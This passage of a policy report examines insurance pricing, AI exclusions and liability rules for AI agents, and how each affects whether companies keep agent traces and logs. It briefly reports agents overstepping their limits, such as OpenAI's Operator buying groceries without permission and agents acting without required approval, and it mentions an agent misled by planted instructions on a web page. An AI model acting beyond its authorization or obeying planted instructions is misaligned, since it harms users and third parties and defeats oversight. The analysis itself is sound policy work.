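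Most policies leave the company with part of the loss, which limits moral hazard. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. If the agent's owner paid a flat premium and bore 72% of the loss, it would spend about $34,900 on monitoring.

Liability insurance can't make up for weak liability, because it covers only what the company would otherwise have to pay. If victims can make the company pay for only a quarter of the harm, a premium that tracks risk starts at $50,000 instead of $200,000, and the first dollar spent on monitoring saves less than a dollar in premiums.

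### Applying for cover and setting the price

Trout and colleagues describe how insurers could handle AI agents, from the insurance application to the claim. Much of this process is still a proposal. Several members of the group work for insurers, brokers or AIUC, which sells insurance for agents.

When the online shop applied for insurance, the insurer would ask whether the refund agent deals with customers directly, whether it carries out actions or only recommends them, and what tools and data it can access. It would also ask about observability tools, incident logs and how often employees overrule the agent. The shop can answer the last question only if it records approvals and rejections. Applicants often give wrong answers on such questionnaires, through misunderstanding or dishonesty, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on audits and tests as well.

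The price starts from the expected loss. Their formula, slightly condensed, is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin).

Suppose an agent handles 200,000 refunds a year, one in every 5,000 is wrongful, and a wrongful refund costs $180 on average. The expected annual loss is 200,000 × 1/5,000 × $180 = $7,200. If the insurer adds 25% for the chance that many customers suffer losses at once, and keeps a quarter of the premium for profit, it charges $7,200 × 1.25 / 0.75 = $12,000. The insurer could also adjust the premium for the shop's safeguards and line of business.

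Logs record how many refunds an agent issues, which is a more direct measure of exposure than the company revenue or size that insurers usually use. Two shops with the same revenue may use agents very differently, so pricing by revenue would make a shop whose agent only answers questions about opening hours subsidize one whose agent regularly pays out money.

The probability is harder to estimate. Car insurers can use years of past claims, but Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to current agents. They suggest running realistic tests to estimate how often an agent fails, and adversarial tests to see how badly it can fail. The shop's own traces would show whether the test cases resemble its interactions with real customers.

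### Monitoring during the policy and paying the claim

The agent the insurer assessed in January may have a new model and a higher refund limit by June. Trout and colleagues propose frequent audits at first. Model providers and cloud companies could later send insurers usage data, much as some car insurers collect driving data. The data could show which model version the shop uses, whether it has switched off a content filter, which tools the agent calls and whether its actions still trigger human approval. Insuring small shops would cost less because nobody would need to inspect them by hand. But a model provider holds only part of the trace, and the shop would have to share information about its business with two other companies.

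Suppose the agent's retry fault causes it to pay 40 duplicate refunds a day, at $180 each, for 30 days, a loss of $216,000. The insurer's claims adjuster has to decide whether the policy covers the loss and how much the insurer owes. Some orders will have two legitimate refunds, perhaps for two broken cups, and the adjuster can use the traces to tell these from the duplicates. If the shop kept no traces, the adjuster has only bank records and the shop's own account of what happened.

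The traces may also show that the shop broke a promise it made in its insurance application. If the shop said that an employee approves every refund above $100, but the traces contain no approvals, the insurer may refuse to pay. This gives the shop some reason to keep incomplete records. An insurer can remove that incentive by making complete logs a condition of payment.

An investigation after the claim can benefit people outside the shop. An insurer with 500 similar customers can ask all of them to check for the same retry fault, and it has reason to because it would pay for the next failure too. Anesthesiology offers an encouraging precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anesthesiologists began to pool their claims data to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients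 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues cite research that credits much of the improvement to such programs, although equipment also improved. The comparison is also limited because a leaked address is much easier to overlook than a patient's death.

### Why an exclusion for model failures needs logs

An exclusion is a clause that lists losses the insurer won't pay for. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because one fault at a model provider could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer can enforce this exclusion only if somebody can establish that the model caused the loss.

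Suppose the agent refunds $180 for a coffee machine 45 days after delivery, although the shop's limit is 30 days. The model may have misread a correct delivery date, the shop's database may have supplied the wrong date, or the shop's instructions may have omitted the limit. The exclusion applies only if the model misread the date. To find the cause, an investigator would have to rerun the same input on the same model without the shop's software, then check the instructions, the retrieved order record and any data the developer used for extra training.

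Telling the three explanations apart requires the exact input, the model version and its settings. A trace with only token counts and a successful tool call fits all three. In US courts, the insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so with only that trace it would probably have to pay, and the shop could benefit from its own poor records. An insurer that wants to rely on this exclusion has to demand full traces before it sells the policy, while it can still refuse the customer.

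Even a full trace may not establish what caused a loss. A model can give different answers to the same input, so it might misread the date in 3 of 50 reruns. The provider may also have withdrawn the old version before anyone can rerun it. If the agent acted on a web page with planted instructions, the page may have changed since, and only a stored copy would show what the agent read. In many cases, the model and the shop will both have contributed to the loss. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Nick Studer, who heads the risk business of the insurance broker Marsh, doubts that anyone can separate AI from the other causes of many ordinary losses. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has reason to oppose broad exclusions, but the difficulty he describes is real.

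Trout and colleagues accept that few claims will be large enough to justify such an investigation. Spending $20,000 to find out who caused a $180 loss would make no sense. But the records still have to exist beforehand, because nobody knows which fault will lead to a $2 million claim.

### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Cyber insurers have tried for decades to make customers safer, so their record is the closest available test. Trout and colleagues think the better insurers succeeded. Their main evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims and the cost of defending them. Among the 20 largest groups of cyber insurers in the United States, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%, more than 20 points below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks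 surged. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.)

Part of this gap would exist even if no insurer had prevented any attacks. The comparison sorts 20 insurer groups by their results, and each quartile contains only five. If the groups differed only in luck, the five luckiest would still look much better than average. A loss ratio also falls when an insurer raises its prices. Claims of $4,000 on a $10,000 premium give a ratio of 40%, and doubling the premium lowers it to 20% without making anyone safer.

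An insurer's choice of customers can have the same effect. Suppose two insurers both charge $10,000 per customer. One accepts only companies with tested backups and expects $3,000 in claims from each. The other accepts anybody and expects $7,000. Their loss ratios are 30% and 70%, although neither has changed how any customer behaves. The first insurer reduces harm only if the companies it rejects improve their backups to get cover instead of buying from the other insurer.

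Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large gaps, and that careful selection, required security measures and advice must also play a part. They note that some specialist insurers with low loss ratios, such as Beazley, also help customers prevent attacks. This makes their explanation more plausible but doesn't show how much of the difference comes from selecting safer customers and how much from preventing attacks. An insurer could find out by offering its monitoring service to a random half of new customers and comparing attacks on the two groups, including those too small for a claim.

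Their second piece of evidence comes from a report by Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance. In Germany, cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. The comparison is consistent with a benefit from insurance, but it can't show how much of the difference insurance caused. Insured businesses may have been improving their security faster anyway, perhaps because large customers or regulators demanded it.

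Most scholars doubt that cyber insurance has reduced harm, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that it can encourage criminals, who may demand larger ransoms when an insurer will pay. This problem is smaller for agents that fail by accident, for example by issuing a duplicate refund, because no criminal is involved. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other failures from the wider debate on insurance. Insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, failed to agree on common requirements, and encouraged policyholders to comply only superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

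The last failure matters most for observability. After a breach, cyber insurers typically connect the customer with a lawyer from an approved list, who then brings in investigators. According to the interviews on data breaches, these lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report. A liability insurer saves money if victims can't prove their claims, so good records can conflict with its interests. It still wants logs that help it price risk, prevent failures and reject invalid claims, but it may not want ones that help a third party sue its customer.

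Insurers have had more success spreading simple measures. They now commonly require a second login step, although Trout and colleagues think competition for customers delayed the requirement until ransomware losses had become severe. An insurer can check for a second login step in minutes, but finding out whether an agent's traces are complete and whether anyone reads the alerts takes much more work.

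### The market at the end of 2026

Most insurance for agents is still silent coverage, meaning that an older policy may cover the risk because its wording neither includes nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent coverage made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. An insurer whose policy doesn't mention agents probably hasn't asked about their logs either, so the premium can't reflect them. Such a policy works like the flat premium in the example. It may also fail the customer. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that silent wording could lead to disputes over claims.

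Insurers are now adding AI exclusions. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three for general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them.

| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
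| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work |

In standard policies, "personal and advertising injury" includes publishing material that violates someone's privacy, so the first two forms could remove cover for a leaked address. A wrongful refund is a purely financial loss and doesn't fit any of these categories, so the shop would need to check whether its cyber and professional liability policies cover it. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading to those policies too.

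*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though not all of them use the clauses. Phillips warns that a broad exclusion could let an insurer contest a claim just because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause. Such a clause would discourage logging, because the trace would prove that an agent took part.

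An exclusion can still improve incentives, because a company that loses its cover for agents bears those losses itself again and so has a reason to monitor its agents. But it may be unable to pay for a large loss, or it may decide not to use agents at all. Allen (2026) emphasizes the second danger in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

A few insurers sell separate policies for agents, with limits of up to $50 million. Cowbell launched one for small and medium-sized American businesses in November, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy covers the customer's own losses and claims by others. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists events that trigger coverage, including when an agent exceeds its authorized scope, acts without a required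 approval or exposes data without permission.

These triggers would be hard to establish without logs. To show that its agent acted without approval, the shop needs a record of the rule and of every approval employees gave that day. It isn't publicly clear whether the policy requires customers to keep such records, because announcements describe what a policy pays for, and the conditions usually appear in the application form or the policy itself. AIUC links its cover to its own certificate, but the standard behind that certificate makes many useful log entries optional.

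Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that does the monitoring doesn't have to trust the customer's logs, and it loses money if its checks fail. But $10 million would cover only two claims of $5 million, so Harbor will need partners with more capital if it wants large customers.

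Insurers have few AI claims to learn from. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date". In a survey at the Lloyd's insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but with so few claims they have had little chance to check that judgment.

### Setting the price from traces

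*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests how an insurer with few claims so far might use traces to price cover. It estimates a price for each run of an agent from what the agent did, whose systems it touched and what the policy covers.

One method sorts every tool call into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, making a payment or deleting. It then scores how many files or records the action could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly the agent would be to blame. It multiplies the combined score by a measure of irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The score for the whole run is 60% of the average across all its actions plus 40% of the average across the riskiest ones. A formula converts the run's score into a probability of loss.

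In one example, a coding agent repairs a program and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. Six of its ten actions only read data and score zero, while the database change scores 0.621. The average across all ten is 0.070, so the run scores 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.29, which the formula converts into a 22% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. The premium, which includes an extra charge for the worst outcomes, is $12,324. A sensible company would use the trace to find the step that needs a trial run rather than pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one task.

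Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated runs. A single price for every customer differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, while the trace-based price differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run. They would soon leave, which would raise the price for everyone else.

The simulation makes traces look more informative than they probably are. It assigned each run a true probability of failure, then generated the run's actions from that probability with some random noise, so the traces were bound to reveal that probability. The score did much worse on 5,000 real traces from coding agents. In a pair of one failed run and one successful run, the failed run would have the higher risk score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

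A check of 300 real traces supports the method's logic but not its dollar amounts. An expert reviewed pre-filled labels and left 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules rank actions sensibly, for instance by rating a deletion as riskier than a search. But reviewers who see a suggested answer first are more likely to agree with it, and there were no actual insurance claims for comparison. Reviewers fully endorsed the reason given for the loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the check doesn't validate the size of losses and that insurers shouldn't use the results as final prices.

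In the same study, accurate premiums alone did not reduce the worst losses, because they only changed who paid. On 1,000 real coding traces, reviewing 18.8% of runs before a risky action cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Using a fixed list of dangerous tools to choose which runs to review reduced that average less, even though it sent 25.7% of runs to review. The study modeled these losses and assumed how much harm each review would prevent, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than the 72% figure.

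Trace-based pricing would give companies a direct reason to keep detailed logs, since an insurer can't offer a lower price for safe behavior it can't see. This pricing works only for agents with a fixed role, such as handling refunds, whose runs an insurer can compare. The insurer would also have to check that customers submit every trace, including the bad ones.

### When one model fails for many customers

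Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing $100,000 this year. The insurer expects about ten claims, or $1 million, and will rarely have more than 20. Now suppose that all the shops use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty update costs every shop $100,000. The expected loss is still $1 million, but if the update is faulty, the insurer owes $100 million, and it would owe even more if it covered more shops.

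The second case is plausible, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The danger is reduced because each provider offers several models that fail in different ways, many developers can switch to another provider, and providers often fix faults quickly. But switching only helps once somebody has noticed the problem, and unlike an outage, a model that has started to misread dates may go unnoticed for weeks.

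For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding large-scale failures at model providers, which can leave deployers with losses that nobody else will cover. In the earlier example, a model update cost a software firm $500,000, and the firm's contract let it recover only $36,000 from the provider. If the firm's insurer also excludes model failures, the firm bears the other $464,000, although it could neither inspect the update nor prevent it. The provider could have tested the update, but the exclusion gives it no new reason to do so.

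Logs could help insurers offer more cover. An insurer whose customers all recorded their model versions could add up how much it would owe if one version failed, and stop selling cover before the total became too large. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same providers.

### Whether to make insurance mandatory

The best argument for compulsory insurance is that some companies are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a developer has $200,000 in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the developer's expected loss is only $2,000 because it can't lose more than its assets. A $20,000 safety check that halved the risk would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but save the developer only $1,000, so the developer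 won't buy it.

If the law required $10 million of cover and the premium tracked risk, the check would lower the premium by $50,000, and the developer would buy it. Victims could also collect their money. But if the law required only $1 million of cover, the check would lower the premium by $5,000, and the developer would skip it again. With a flat premium, even full cover would give the developer no reason to buy the check.

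The history of workplace injury insurance offers some support for a mandate. American states began to require this insurance in the early 1900s, and Trout and colleagues report that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. They credit better technology and safety practices, which insurers' inspectors helped to spread. But unlike an injured worker, a person whose address an agent has leaked may not know about the harm or who is responsible, so the insurer may never face a claim.

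Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that insurers can improve safety most for rare disasters that harm outsiders, and much less for small losses and faulty products, where customers and courts already put pressure on companies. He favors requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and only from the few companies that develop the most advanced models, and he opposes a broad requirement with low limits and loose conditions. Ideally, these companies would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so that each would have a reason to watch the others. The law would bar a company from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

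Critics doubt that anyone can price such disasters. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear power, where insurers estimated one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found this roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. But the insurers' estimate remained useful because reactors change slowly and stay in service for decades, while an estimate for an AI model may be out of date within months. Compulsory insurance could also give insurers more political influence, or give governments an excuse not to regulate directly.

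The case for requiring insurance is currently weak for ordinary agents such as the shop's. The losses they typically cause are small enough for the shop to pay, and insurers can't yet price them well. A mandate would mostly add a flat premium to the shop's costs. It would help observability more if it also required insurers to check the logs of the agents they cover, but a government willing to write that rule could require the logs directly.

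## Liability rules

Liability law determines who must pay for a harm, and therefore what a liability insurer must cover. It also determines what the victim must prove to be compensated. The rules on proof matter most for record-keeping because the company that ran the agent usually holds the evidence.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays no matter how careful it was. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that US courts usually apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims about defective products.

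The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under the Hand formula, it is negligent to skip a precaution if

*B* < *P* · *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the loss it would prevent and *L* the size of that loss. In the earlier example, $50,000 of logging would have halved the $200,000 of expected harm to outsiders each year. Leaving it out is negligent, because $50,000 is less than the $100,000 of harm it would prevent.

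The company couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors keep no logs either. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, quote another of Hand's opinions, *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, for the rule that an industry's usual practice doesn't settle what care is due.

If victims could prove all the harm, the company would install the logging under either rule. But in the earlier example, victims could prove only 20% of the harm without logs and 80% with them.

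| Harm that victims can prove | Rule | Company's cost without logs | Company's cost with logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Negligence | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| All of it | Strict liability | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| 20% without logs, 80% with | Negligence | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 20% without logs, 80% with | Strict liability | $40,000 | $130,000 |

When victims can prove only a limited share of the harm without logs, the company keeps no logs under either rule, but strict liability discourages logging far more. Under strict liability, logs help victims collect for the harm that still occurs, whereas under negligence a company that has taken reasonable care owes them nothing. Logging would become worthwhile under negligence once victims could prove more than 25% of the harm without logs, but under strict liability the threshold would be 65%.

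The negligence figures are optimistic, because a victim must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented their loss. In this example, logging would have prevented half of the losses, so the chance that it would have helped any one victim is 50%. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so the company could win even if it admitted that it kept no logs.

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts adopted strict liability for products from the mid-twentieth century partly because injured people struggled to show what a manufacturer had done wrong. But strict liability doesn't always remove the argument about care. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* describes a design as defective if a feature presents more risk than benefit. A victim who complains that the refund agent should have had an alert is criticizing its design, so they would have to argue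 about costs and benefits again.

### Proving what caused the harm

Both rules require the victim to prove causation. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer can point to the product's many lawful uses, and no person decided to copy anything.

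*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) specifies what a record must contain for an investigator to measure how much a particular step contributed to the outcome. An ordinary trace shows the order of the steps, but to test whether one step made the difference, the investigator has to rerun the agent with only that step changed. This requires a record of the random choices behind the model's output, the exact software and hardware that ran it, and the outside data as each tool read it. A developer can make the random choices reproducible at no cost when designing the agent, but can't add this later. Nobody has yet tried the specification on a live system.

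Courts will often need only the trace to find the cause of an error. If the trace shows that the model proposed a $180 refund and the scaffolding sent $1,800, the error was in the scaffolding. Rerunning the agent would be more useful if a misleading note in the customer's account and a badly worded instruction might each have caused the refund, especially if different companies wrote them.

### Companies that can't pay

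Liability has less effect on a judgment-proof company, one whose assets are worth less than the damages it could owe. Suppose a developer with $1 million in assets builds an agent with a 5% chance each year of causing a $4 million loss. The expected annual loss is $200,000, but the developer would bear only $50,000 of it, so it acts as if its loss share were 0.25. In the model of security spending, it would therefore spend nothing on monitoring, although the efficient amount is $50,000.

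Stricter liability doesn't help here, but negligence may work better. With $1.5 million in assets, the developer would spend about $11,200 on monitoring under strict liability. Under negligence, it would spend the full $50,000, because it would then owe nothing, whereas if it skipped the monitoring it would expect to lose $75,000. This result depends on the court being able to recognize reasonable care.

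However, Trout also describes a small effect, identified by the economist T. Randolph Beard, that increases spending on care. If an accident bankrupts a company, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care is slightly cheaper than it looks. For the developer with $1 million, this effect raises spending from nothing to about $1,200. The effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, so it offers little protection against rare disasters.

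Compulsory insurance is one remedy. Another, proposed by law professor Gabriel Weil, is to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a disaster too large to insure. For example, if 100 accidents of a certain kind happen for every $100 million disaster, an extra $1 million in damages for each accident would make the company pay for the disaster in advance. But larger awards in small cases would also increase how much each piece of evidence could cost the company, giving it more reason to keep poor records.

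### When missing records count against the company

A rule of evidence can give the company a reason to keep logs instead. Suppose a court presumes that the agent caused the harm whenever the company has no record to show otherwise. The company in the example then expects to pay for all $200,000 of harm if it has no logs, but still pays $130,000, including the cost of logging, if it has them. Keeping logs now saves it $70,000, whereas without the presumption it would lose $90,000 by keeping them.

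Presumptions differ in strength. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), which proposes one for disputes over training data, distinguishes the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. If a presumption shifts only the burden of production, the developer must produce some evidence, and the other side must then prove its case as usual. If it shifts the burden of persuasion, the developer must convince the court. A developer with no traces might meet the burden of production by having an engineer testify that the agent normally checks refund amounts, but would find the burden of persuasion much harder to meet.

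*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) suggests a presumption of liability for developers of agents. A victim would have to show that the injury resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or the industry's best practices. The developer would then be liable unless it disproved this or, where no standards exist, showed that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost because they control an agent's design. The proposal doesn't mention logs, so it would encourage logging only if best practice included it. A developer that followed OpenTelemetry's defaults, for example, could still have no record of the refund amount.

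Presuming harm also has drawbacks. People who suffered no loss could file claims that a company without logs can't disprove, and companies would have a reason to store more personal data than they need. The rule doesn't guarantee better records either. In the earlier example, a $10,000 live check that stored nothing reduced the harm to $120,000, so a company that used it would pay $130,000 in total, the same as with logging.

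### What the EU directive presumes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that enter the market or go into service after December 8, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The firm that built the refund agent would count as a manufacturer. The model provider could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

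Under Article 9, a victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. Article 10 lists what a court must presume.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule against this kind of harm | The product was defective |
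| The victim shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Victims must still prove the damage itself, so harm isn't presumed under the directive as it is in the numerical example.

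It also doesn't presume a defect merely because a company kept no records. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A court can make a company compile and explain the data it has, but a company that never created a trace has no trace to hand over. The last presumption in the table may help the victim here, since missing traces make a defect harder to prove. But the victim must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, which may require the trace.

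An important exception covers products that lack the means to log their operation although the law requires them. The recitals of the European Union's directive, the introductory paragraphs that explain it, cite this as an example of a broken safety rule, and a court should presume that such a product is defective. This presumption strengthens a legal duty to keep logs but has no effect where no such duty exists. The wording also concerns whether the product can keep logs, so it doesn't clearly cover a shop that bought an agent with proper logging and switched the logging off.

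The directive also covers few of the losses that an ordinary business agent causes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The directive excludes purely financial losses and privacy violations, so it doesn't cover a wrongful refund or the leaked address, though the victim may have a claim under data protection or national law. A customer whose family photos an agent deleted could claim, unless they could restore the photos from a backup for free.

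Where it does apply, the directive fixes some of the problems with contracts. A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a cap at one year's fees would not bind the victim. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, which helps when one is bankrupt. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise from later software updates under its control. But the disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the case. A victim who sued the agent's developer would need national law to get records from a model provider that wasn't a defendant.

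A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have supported claims based on fault. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), courts could have ordered providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if the providers refused. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025, because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of leaks and financial losses must therefore rely mostly on each country's own laws.

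### Who pays along the chain

Courts have decided few cases about what agents do, and the best-known one concerns a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that Moffatt could apply for the discount within 90 days of traveling. But the airline's policy required an application before the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

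Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted by Low, 2024, on a mailing list for legal scholars). On the same list, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The case is still a useful example of how a user can prove what a chatbot said, because Moffatt had a screenshot of its answer. A person whose address an agent sends to a stranger has no such record.

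California has since written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone else in the chain. The law doesn't settle whether the shop, the developer or the model provider should pay, and it creates no presumption from missing logs.

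Suppliers may face claims directly. In July 2024, a federal court in California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that a job applicant could sue the maker of software that screens applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling was preliminary and didn't decide whether the software had discriminated. Haykel also points to *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which, in August 2025, an American jury held Tesla partly liable for a crash involving its Autopilot for the first time. The driver's inattention was a major issue, but Haykel expects user inattention to be a weaker defense for AI agents, because companies sell them as working without close supervision.

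*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) warns against simply borrowing the law on human agents, which makes an employer's liability depend partly on how much control it has over the worker. A company could then reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less. Kolt would instead consider how well each party could have prevented the harm and whether it has the resources to repair the damage. By these criteria, the shop should pay if it set the refund limit too high, and the model provider should pay if an update made the model misread dates for every customer. A large provider might also have to pay when a small developer can't, which would give the provider a reason to check how developers monitor their agents.

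Kolt also draws on a more useful part of agency law, which holds employers liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent. Applied to AI, this rule would make poor monitoring itself a ground for liability. If courts expect more care from specialists, however, OpenAI or Google might avoid building agents for particular fields, such as medicine, and leave those fields to companies with fewer resources for safety.

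### When the user shares the blame

A developer can also argue that the user was careless. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs for the journalist Geoffrey Fowler without his permission. Fowler had logged the agent into an online grocery account that held his payment details. In court, the outcome of such a case could depend heavily on the state. The table uses Haykel's count of state rules, which leaves out South Dakota's unusual rule, and assumes a $10,000 loss.

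| Rule on shared fault | Where it applies | User 10% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | 4 states and Washington, DC | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 50% or more bars it | 10 states | $9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 51% or more bars it | 23 states | $9,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Fault only reduces the payment | 12 states | $9,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |

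These rules give a developer good reason to record what the user did, such as which permissions they granted and which warnings they dismissed, but less reason to record its own software's mistakes. A detailed trace from a developer could therefore still favor the developer.

### Immunity in return for safeguards

Haykel describes two bills from 2025 that would protect companies from lawsuits if they adopted safeguards. California's SB 813 would let the attorney general authorize private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their AI systems, though the professionals would remain liable. In return, developers would have to publish information about training data,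 limitations and known failures.

Immunity removes a company's fear that its own records will help victims sue, but it may not make logging worthwhile. In the provability example, a company with complete immunity would still pay $50,000 for its logs. With neither logs nor immunity, it pays victims $40,000, so it would still prefer not to log. If it agreed to log in exchange for immunity anyway, victims would receive nothing for the remaining $100,000 of harm. The presumption about missing records gives companies a stronger incentive to log and leaves victims with a claim.

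The conditions for immunity also have to cover the right records. Published information about a product's limitations, as in the RISE Act, doesn't show what an agent did on a particular day. Under SB 813, private certifiers would depend on developers for their income, so Haykel fears they would compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. The attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. Careless developers could also stay out of the scheme, although they could then still be sued.

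Haykel suggests narrower protections, such as a cap on damages. Another option, for which Haykel cites Weil, would protect developers only against claims by their customers and leave them liable to everyone else. A shop can negotiate with its supplier, compare products and insist on logs, but the woman whose address leaked never agreed to any terms. Protecting developers only against customers' claims is the most sensible version for observability, because it keeps them liable for harm to other people, where customers' choices put the least pressure on companies.

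### Compensation without fault

A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Haykel's examples include the US vaccine injury program, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and the no-fault car insurance used in 12 states. Administrators of a fund for agents would have to confirm only that the harm occurred and belonged to a covered category. Haykel suggests a pilot for financial agents that would cover unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount.

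A compensation fund that companies pay into would help people with losses too small to justify a lawsuit. But equal contributions would give companies no more reason to monitor their agents than a flat insurance premium does. If the fund were voluntary, companies with safe agents might leave to avoid subsidizing the others. Contributions would also be hard to set, because agents do varied work and there is little data on their failures.

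The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund avoids part of this problem by paying victims first, then recovering the money from whoever was responsible. A similar fund for agents would need traces to decide which company to pursue. It could also charge members without traces more. Victims of undiscovered leaks would still receive nothing, because they wouldn't know to apply.

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that private insurance covers unexpected losses more efficiently than liability without fault, as it does for car accidents and medical bills. Someone who bought such a policy would be paid quickly. But the company running the agent would have no new reason to monitor it unless the insurer could recover the money from that company, which again requires proof.

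### Innovation and open-source software

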